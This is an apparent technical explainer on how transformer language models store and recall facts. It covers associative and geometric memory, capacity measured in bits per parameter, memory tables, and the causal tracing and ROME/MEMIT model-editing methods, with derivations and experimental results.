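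*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient layout in which all facts share all neurons. The title refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. A matrix built by adding outer products follows a version of this rule.

Their analysis depends on the decoding margin, which is the right answer's score minus a competitor's score. A memory has stored a set of facts if every margin is positive. In the table above, the smallest margins for the three keys are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. For fact $i$ and a competing answer $v_j$, the margin splits into two parts:

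$$\gamma_{ij} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i \; K(k_i, k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t \; K(k_t, k_i)}_{\text{crosstalk}}.$$

The function $K$, called a kernel, measures how similar two keys are. In a linear memory it is the dot product. For the key $(1, 0)$ and the competitor $v_3$, the signal is 1 and the crosstalk is −0.6, which gives the margin of 0.4.

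A nonlinear layer can use a kernel that treats partly similar keys as less similar. If $K$ is the square of the dot product, the overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36 and the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The gain is much larger in high dimensions, where a typical overlap of 1/64 becomes 1/4,096.

Garcia and colleagues approximate this squared kernel with a gated MLP that has no SiLU. Two random matrices $A$ and $G$ map an input $x$ to the hidden vector $\phi(x) = Ax \odot Gx$. With suitable scaling, the dot product of two hidden vectors equals, on average, the square of the dot product of their inputs. The output matrix $B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$ is then a linear associative memory. Each key $\phi(k_i)$ is a pattern of activation across the whole hidden layer, so no neuron is dedicated to a single fact.

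They also prove that any MLP of the form $B\phi(x)$ is equivalent to such a memory after a correction called whitening. Take $F$ inputs $x_i$ and let $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$ be the layer's outputs on them. Storing these pairs as outer products gives

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top = B\hat\Sigma, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top.$$

The result is the layer's own output matrix, distorted by $\hat\Sigma$, which records how strongly the hidden neurons are active and how far they are active together. Whitening multiplies by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ to remove the distortion. For every input $z$, the layer therefore satisfies

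$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, z), \qquad K(x, z) = \phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \phi(z).$$

This is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of inputs varied enough for $\hat\Sigma$ to have an inverse. Like Geva and colleagues' key-value formula, it holds even for random weights, so it isn't evidence that a trained MLP has stored those particular inputs. But it means the analysis of signal and crosstalk also applies to ordinary MLPs.

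For random keys and values, a hidden width of $m$ and some constant $C$, the smallest margin in Garcia and colleagues' construction is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \ln F}{md}}.$$

It stays positive as long as $md$ grows in proportion to $F \ln F$. An MLP with $W$ weights can therefore store a number of facts proportional to $W/\log W$ ($\Theta(W/\log W)$). No design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A network with $b$ bits per weight has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, and there are $F^F$ ways to assign one of $F$ answers to each of $F$ keys, so $bW$ must be at least $F\log_2 F$. Allen-Zhu and Li measured about two bits per weight in trained models. The upper and lower bounds don't quite match, because the construction assumes weights are exact real numbers and needs another logarithmic factor in total bits when their precision is limited.

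The vectors in a language model aren't random, and clustered keys or values increase crosstalk. To test how much this matters, Garcia and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, and stored up to 16,384 of these input-output pairs in MLPs of their own design. The number of weights needed to store $F$ pairs still grew roughly as $F \log F$. This suggests that the theory holds for realistic vectors, but it doesn't show how Qwen's own MLP works.

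### Why the margin has to be well above zero

Inside a transformer, attention supplies the input to the MLP, and that input rarely matches a stored key exactly. Suppose the three-fact memory should receive the key $(0, 1)$, but attention puts 30 per cent of its weight on the token whose vector is $(1, 0)$. The memory then receives $(0.3, 0.7)$, which gives scores of 0.3 for $v_1$, 0.7 for $v_2$ and 0.74 for $v_3$. It returns $v_3$ instead of $v_2$, even though it has stored the correct fact. With 20 per cent of the weight on the wrong token, it would still have returned $v_2$.

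Garcia and colleagues observed this in a one-layer transformer. They trained the attention layer to pick a key out of a string of junk tokens, froze it, and then inserted MLPs of increasing width, trained separately on 2,048 facts. An MLP alone answered every question correctly once its smallest margin was above zero, but the whole block became accurate only at larger widths, when the margin was well above zero. The error in attention's output also grew with the number of junk tokens.

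By the formula above, guaranteeing a margin of 0.5 takes only four times as many weights as guaranteeing one just above zero, regardless of the number of facts. A transformer block can therefore store facts at the same rate as a separate MLP, as long as attention's error stays below a limit. That limit depends on the margin and on how sharply the MLP's output changes with its input.

In tests inside transformer blocks, Nichani and colleagues' MLP construction needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as Garcia and colleagues' best construction to store the same number of facts. The latter fits its matrices to the facts by least squares instead of drawing $A$ and $G$ at random. This is a saving over earlier theory, not over the MLPs in real language models, and the construction still needed up to three times as many parameters as MLPs trained by gradient descent.

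For this comparison, Garcia and colleagues had to stop attention from memorising facts itself. They fixed its value and output weights and required each block to work with a new set of facts after changing only the MLP. When they instead tested blocks on the facts used in training, with a slightly lower pass mark, most designs stored two to eight times as many facts for the same number of parameters, apparently because attention was storing some of them.

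### Changing facts by swapping the MLP

If a single MLP holds all the facts, replacing it should change them without affecting anything else. Garcia and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books, with each fact phrased in 16 ways. A frozen MLP held the book-author pairs, a small second module handled the wording, and a learned router mixed their outputs. To edit the model, they trained a new MLP on the whole revised list and replaced the old one with it.

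With 10 per cent of the authors changed, the edited model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines performance on new answers, rephrased questions and unedited facts. Perplexity on the other words in the sentences rose by 2 per cent. AlphaEdit, the best of three existing methods, scored 0.550. ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix for each edit, got 83 per cent of the new answers right but only 0.1 per cent of the unedited ones.

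The comparison favours swapping, because the experimenters had a complete list of the stored facts and had designed the model to keep them in one replaceable part. Ordinary language models have no such list or part. Even in this setup, an MLP trained only to rank the right author first was 100 per cent accurate by itself, but the transformer built around it reached only about 90 per cent. Garcia and colleagues avoided this drop by training the MLP to reproduce each author's vector as closely as possible.

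### Facts in the embeddings

All these constructions start from fixed vectors for Kenya and Nairobi that say nothing about how the two are related, so the matrices have to supply the link. But training adjusts the embeddings as well, and it could put the link there. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this geometric memory. With $\Phi(u)$ for the embedding of token $u$, the simplest versions of the two kinds of memory score $v$ as a continuation of $u$ by

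$$\underbrace{\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v)}_{\text{associative}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)}_{\text{geometric}}.$$

In one experiment, transformers memorised a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. The training data included every link between neighbouring nodes, in both directions, and the full route from the root to some of the endpoints. The models then had to name the first node on the route to an endpoint whose full route they had never seen. With an associative memory, a model would have to work back from the endpoint one link at a time, for up to ten links, within a single prediction. This should be very hard to learn by gradient descent when nothing in training rewards the intermediate steps. Yet in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models reached accuracies of up to 100 per cent.

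The model could find the first node by its similarity to the endpoint because the embeddings of nodes on the same path had moved close together. This happened even in models trained only on single links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why this geometric memory forms. In small graphs it took about a hundred training steps, while an associative memory formed within two, and for graphs like these it isn't appreciably more compact. They consider the associative view sufficient for unrelated facts.

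Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, apply the idea to facts with subjects and relations. Each of $R$ relations randomly pairs $N$ subjects with $N$ answers, one to one. All relations share the same answers, the case that Nichani and colleagues excluded. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store all $NR$ facts with an embedding dimension of $6R\log N + 1$ and an MLP width of order $R\log N$.

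In this construction, a subject's embedding contains one block for each relation, and each block holds a short code for that relation's answer. The code can be short because telling $N$ answers apart takes only about $\log N$ numbers. The MLP uses the relation in the prompt to select the matching block. It does this in the same way for every subject and stores no facts itself.

This moves parameters from the MLP to the embedding table, which has a row for each subject, but the total number of parameters is about the same as before. In one of the paper's experiments, 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each fitted into 128 dimensions. The input embedding table had 524,288 weights, or eight for each fact.

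### Telling the two accounts apart

If the weight matrices hold the facts, freezing the embeddings at random values should do little harm, and an MLP trained on one set of facts should be useless for another. If the embeddings hold the facts, a linear map should be able to read the answers from them, and an MLP trained on the old facts should work with new ones once the embeddings encode them.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested these predictions in one-layer transformers trained on random facts, with either learned or frozen input embeddings. To test new facts, they froze the trained model, drew new random answers, and calculated subject embeddings that would encode those answers.

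| Test | Learned embeddings | Frozen random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions needed for 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth in dimensions with $N$ subjects, at a fixed MLP width | As $\log N$ | Roughly as $N$ |
| Reading answers from subject embeddings with a linear map | Nearly perfect | Chance |
| New facts with the old MLP | Substantial accuracy | Near chance |
| Errors that name another attribute of the same subject, at about 57% accuracy | 84% | 39% |

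With frozen embeddings, the growth in the required dimension $d$ fits Nichani and colleagues' parameter count. At a fixed width, the number of MLP weights is proportional to $d$, so $d$ has to grow in proportion to the number of facts $N$. When Ravfogel and colleagues let the width grow with $d$, the number of weights grew as $d^2$, and the required $d$ grew only as about $\sqrt{N}$.

The errors in the last row come from models too small to store everything. If the answers for one subject share an embedding that is too short, the model should mix them up, for example by giving a person's workplace as their birthplace. Most errors with learned embeddings are of this kind. Many errors with frozen embeddings are too, far more than the 0.4 per cent expected by chance. One such mistake therefore wouldn't show how a model stores its facts.

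Garcia and colleagues changed what a model recalled by replacing its MLP and keeping its embeddings. In the test with new facts, Ravfogel and colleagues did so by replacing the embeddings and keeping the MLP. Both could succeed because Garcia and colleagues had frozen the embeddings before storing any facts, while Ravfogel and colleagues had let them change during training. A one-layer transformer can evidently work either way, and it seems to put much of the information in its embeddings when they are free to change.

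A name of several tokens, such as "Michael Jordan", has no row of its own in the embedding table. The weights of the early layers therefore have to supply Jordan's sport, even though large language models train their embeddings, which might seem to favour the geometric account. The early MLPs could then act as an associative memory that writes facts into the subject's vector, and later layers could select from that vector as the geometric account describes. This would fit the three-step account of recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

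Ravfogel and colleagues looked for linearly readable facts in five pretrained models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. A linear map applied at the last token of a subject's name could often predict the answer's vector in the unembedding matrix. On Wikipedia facts that the models could recall, it ranked the right token first 53 to 55 per cent of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The readout worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers and less well on the input embeddings, which is consistent with the layers adding much of the information. It can't show which weights supplied the facts or whether the model uses them in this form. Replacing the MLP or rewriting the embeddings could test this, but those experiments were done in one-layer models.

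## How many bits a parameter holds

In theory, a well-designed MLP can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights, but an MLP trained in the ordinary way may store fewer. To measure how much models learn to store, researchers train them on random data whose information content is known exactly, then calculate how many bits of it each model has stored.

### Measuring memory by code length

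The measure comes from data compression. If a model gives a piece of text $x$ the probability $p(x)$, a standard method called arithmetic coding can use the model to compress $x$ into about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. This is the text's code length, and it gets shorter as the model predicts the text better. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under the random process that generated the data. A model that has learned nothing about $x$ needs at least $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits on average, so the stored information is the saving:

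$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) + \log_2 p(x)\big).$$

Suppose that each of 1,000 invented people works for one of 16 employers, chosen at random. Without the training data, the best prediction gives each employer a probability of 1/16, so encoding one person's employer takes 4 bits. A trained model that gives the right employer a probability of 1/2 needs only 1 bit, so it has stored 3 bits about that person. If it does equally well on everyone, it has stored 3,000 bits, and if it has 1,500 parameters, it holds 2 bits per parameter. This measure differs from accuracy, because a model that has narrowed each person's employer down to two equally likely candidates has stored three-quarters of the information but gets only half the answers right.

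The employers have to be random for this to work. If everyone in a town worked for the same firm, the model could learn that one rule and predict thousands of employers without storing anything about the individuals.

### About two bits per parameter for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The employer determined the working city, and the other values were random. Each person's attributes contained 47.6 bits of information, and the name added a few more. Each attribute had 50 sentence templates, so the same facts appeared in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li summed the loss over only the names and attribute values, so learning to write "was born in" did not add to a model's bit count.

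Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that followed the GPT-2 design and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size, and no model exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

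Conditions are much worse in web text. When seven-eighths of the training text described other people, too many for the model to learn, the model's capacity for the useful facts, each seen 100 times in training, fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

A model can't always use the facts it stores to answer questions. After some training on questions about half of the people, the models could answer most questions about the other half. But earlier work by the same researchers found that models trained on only one wording of each biography could recite the facts but answer almost no questions about them. Such models store nearly as many bits per parameter as the ones that could answer.

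Rounding the trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits barely changed capacity. The rounded models store about a quarter of the theoretical limit of 8 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though a model trained with 4-bit weights from the start might store more.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter for random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the total amount they memorised stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters,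 it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete strings.

Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

This is compatible with the 2-bit figure because the two experiments count different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, which takes up capacity that the fact count leaves out. The amount of training also differed. At the batch size Morris and colleagues used, a model trained on 36,000 strings would see each one more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. Both figures are amounts reached in training, not upper limits on what the weights could hold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to random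 labels in a different family of small transformers and got only 0.78 bits per parameter.

For real text, the true probability $Q(x)$ is unknown, and a sentence can have a short code because the model has learned English. Morris and colleagues therefore separate *unintended memorisation*, which is information about a particular training passage, from *generalisation*, which is information about the process that produces such passages. They compare the model being tested with a reference model, usually one trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits under the reference model and 150 under the tested model, 50 bits count as unintended memorisation. If it takes 210 bits under the tested model, the count is zero. A weaker reference model would make more of the saving look like memorisation.

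The models trained on web pages memorised individual passages until the information in the dataset exceeded their capacity. Then unintended memorisation fell and predictions on unseen text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. Large language models are far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, but its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, so it can have memorised only a small part of that text in detail.

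### Capacity of attention and MLP weights

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models with MLP layers a quarter of the usual size and models with no MLP layers. After 1,000 exposures, both kinds still stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, shrinking the MLPs made almost no difference, but removing them lowered capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

A model without MLP layers stores less in total, because removing them takes away two-thirds of the weights in each block. But the remaining weights can evidently store facts just as densely if training lasts long enough. The embeddings can't account for this, because the biographies used only 3,275 different tokens. In a model with the shape of the smallest GPT-2 and no MLPs, the embeddings for those tokens would be about 8 per cent of the weights. So attention weights can store facts, although this doesn't show how much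 they store in a model that also has MLPs.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, compared the two kinds of layer more directly. A LoRA adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Only the adapter changes during training, so everything the model learns has to be stored in it. The researchers attached adapters with about 37,000 parameters to different parts of a small transformer and trained them on the same kind of random strings. The last row of the table shows the result of training all 2.2 million of the model's own weights instead.

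| Weights trained | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 64,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on attention layers | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Adapter on MLP layers | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on both | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| The whole model | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |

The MLP adapter stored nearly twice as much as the attention adapter after 16,000 steps, but only 1.5 times as much after 256,000. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from learning speed, which fits the finding that removing MLPs did harm only when training was short. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter 0.53, but that comparison stopped at 16,000 steps.

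Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter changes the vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts only through averages over earlier positions. This plausibly explains the difference. But an adapter is a low-rank change to a network whose other weights stay fixed, so the 1.5 ratio may not hold for attention matrices trained from scratch.

### The same total in different matrices

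A total in bits doesn't show which matrices hold the information. For example, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured capacity in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* by looking for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact during training. For their six largest datasets, the result was 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the figure for biographies.

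But every subject and answer had its own token, so the embedding table grew with the number of facts. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The model that memorised it had about 316,000 weights in the embedding table and 4,617 outside it. Even if each weight outside the table held 32 bits, they could store only about a fifth of the information. The rest had to be in the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues also found facts in the embeddings of their one-layer models. Basareh and colleagues conclude that capacity grows exponentially with a transformer's width, but they showed this only for models with an embedding for every entity.

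This kind of arithmetic doesn't help with ordinary language models, because their attention and MLP layers are both large enough to store a lot of information. When Allen-Zhu and Li deleted the last layer from models near full capacity, the models could lose much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. They compare the layers to the combination locks on a safe, which work only together. That may be right, but deleting a layer can also prevent the model from retrieving facts stored in other layers.

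### Mixtures of experts and newer designs

The capacity of a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on its total number of parameters, not on the number active on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li's model had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time. After 1,000 exposures, it held roughly 1.5 bits per parameter, counting all its parameters, which was only 1.3 times lower than a dense model's capacity. After 100 exposures, its capacity was 1.5 times lower. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) tested memory for phone books and found that mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones with the same total number of parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts were active.

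Released models show a similar pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on obscure factual questions. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, while the number of parameters active on each token explained 41 per cent. Models of a given size showed no clear improvement over time, although they improved rapidly on reasoning benchmarks. The scores measure correct answers rather than bits, but they provide no evidence that recent models store many more obscure facts per parameter.

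Some experimental architectures store more knowledge, at least when training is short. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) repeated the biography test at 100 exposures with linear models, which replace ordinary attention with a running summary of fixed size. The linear models stored about 40 per cent more knowledge than transformers but could carry out far fewer steps of reasoning.

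### Separate memory tables

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University moved part of a model's storage into a separate table called Engram. At two layers, a fixed hash function converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers. The model fetches those rows, uses a gate between 0 and 1 to scale down the result if it doesn't fit the context, and adds it to the residual stream. Since the model reads only a few rows per token, the table can be very large without slowing the model much. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar table.

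Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, though they don't give a capacity in bits. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and in the other a table with 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts. The table raised scores from 48.8 to 50.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA, which covers less popular facts. The score on a reasoning benchmark rose more, from 50.9 to 55.9. The table therefore doesn't seem to hold many more facts than the experts it replaced. Its main benefit may be that the early layers no longer need to combine the tokens of a name. The vectors at layer 5 of the model with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other model.

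When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual benchmarks, compared with 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of knowledge. But the table may only supply a vector for a phrase such as "Princess of Wales", which the experts in later layers need in order to look up facts about her.

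One can also write a fact into known rows of such a table. *User as Engram* (2026) did this with up to 1,000 facts. When each fact had its own rows, the best models recalled at least 98 per cent of the facts. When the facts shared one table, recall fell from 68 per cent with 100 facts to 35 per cent with 1,000. The models differed in width, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the drop within the shared table is what crosstalk would produce.

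## Locating and editing facts by intervention

An ordinary transformer has no index of its facts, unlike a memory table with numbered rows, so anyone who wants to change a fact must first decide which weights to change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed causal tracing to look for the layers and token positions that matter when the model recalls a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to write a new fact into one of those layers.

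### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the residual stream vector at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The model can then no longer identify the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. The third run starts with the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter restores the saved clean vector at one chosen token and layer, then lets the remaining layers run. If the probability recovers, that vector contained much of the information the model needed to produce the answer. Repeating the third run for every token and layer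 maps where this information is during the computation.

With $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ after restoring the vector $h$, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) could complete correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27 per cent, and the noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector helped most at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop.

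Restoring only what one kind of layer adds to the residual stream separates the effect of MLP layers from that of attention. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so the experiment restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

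Another test restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of it. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to change the subject's vector in a way the model needs, and later MLP layers at that token seem to matter little after that. This agrees with the lookup of athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B and with the three-step account of recall.

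The pattern has exceptions. The decisive token was "Windows" for a question about who makes Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" for one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, early attention layers at the subject's last token also had a visible effect, and Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights there may store some of the facts.

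Tracing also restores vectors, not weights. The vector at layer 15 combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so a large effect there doesn't identify the matrix that supplied the fact. Restoring ten layers at once makes the location even less precise. To connect these results to weights, Meng and colleagues conjectured that the middle MLP layers each add properties of the subject to its vector, and that any one of these layers could store any given fact equally well. They tested this by trying to write facts into one of them.

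### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME changes one matrix, the output matrix $W$ of a single middle MLP layer. It treats this matrix as a linear associative memory, in which a key is the pattern of activation across the whole hidden layer and a value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Put the existing keys in the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values in the columns of $V$. Suppose that training has found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

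$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep this error as small as possible while returning a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$, so the problem is

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat WK - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat Wk_* = v_*.$$

A vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers enforces the constraint, and the derivative is now zero when

$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

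Subtracting the first condition from this one and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Requiring that $\hat Wk_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The edit adds one rank-one component. It writes the difference between the new value and the old one, and it reads the direction $C^{-1}k_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ turns the reading direction away from directions that are common among existing keys. In two dimensions, suppose that

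$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The existing keys then lie mostly along the first axis. After division by the denominator, the reading direction is $(0.2, 0.8)$. The key $(1, 1)$ gets the full change, and the key $(1, 0)$, which lies along the first axis, gets a fifth of it. Without $C$, the reading direction would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $(1, 0)$ would get half.

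The keys stored in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the layer's hidden activations on Wikipedia text. To get $k_*$, they run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random passages and average the hidden activations at the name's last token. They then keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find $v_*$, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. Some such penalty is necessary because the key depends only on the subject, so the edited layer will output the new vector for any question about the Space Needle.

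### How well ROME works

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Each comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about similar subjects, such as other physicists, whose facts should stay the same. The table gives the results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. An edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and a fact about a similar subject counts as preserved if the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

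| Method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to new wordings. ROME mostly avoided both problems, and it did about as well in GPT-J. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL's output described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The model still wrongly gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit. The success measure is lenient, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than one particular alternative. ROME also works in one direction only, so changing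 the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks.

Meng and colleagues tried making the edit at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token, and it carried over best to new wordings around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. They took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts across several layers

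ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeating it soon damages the model. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that ROME still worked after ten edits to GPT-J but was getting worse by 32. Their method, MEMIT, writes a batch of facts at once and spreads them over several MLP layers.

Within a layer, MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise. It minimises the squared error over the old and new facts together, so it can miss each new value slightly in order to protect the rest, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the main one between the two objectives. With the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and their desired values in the columns of $V_1$, the change to the matrix is

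$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old facts get. For a single new fact with key $k$, this update has the same reading direction as ROME's, but its denominator is $1 + k^\top C_0^{-1}k$ instead of $k^\top C_0^{-1}k$, so in the two-dimensional example the key $(1, 1)$ would get 56 per cent of the intended change.

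MEMIT edits MLP layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, the range that causal tracing pointed to. For each fact, it first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each layer's edit because changing one layer alters the keys in the next.

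After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, and in 88.6 per cent when the prompt was rephrased. For neighbouring facts, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 73.7 per cent of cases, compared with 83.5 per cent before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, which is chance level. MEMIT also worked in GPT-NeoX, scoring 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 per cent on the same measures. Some kinds of fact were harder to edit than others, and all the methods had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

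### Tracing barely predicts which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and storage determines where to edit, the two sets of results should also agree for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

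At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their tracing peak in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits inside that range still worked on them.

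The result is less dramatic than the correlation suggests, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with rephrased prompts and neighbouring facts, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing vectors instead of restoring them.

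They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried to suppress the true answer, strengthen it, or make the model produce it even with noise on the subject, rather than insert a false answer. Across all tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance. The clearest positive relationship came from fine-tuning the model to answer correctly despite the noise, a task with little practical use.

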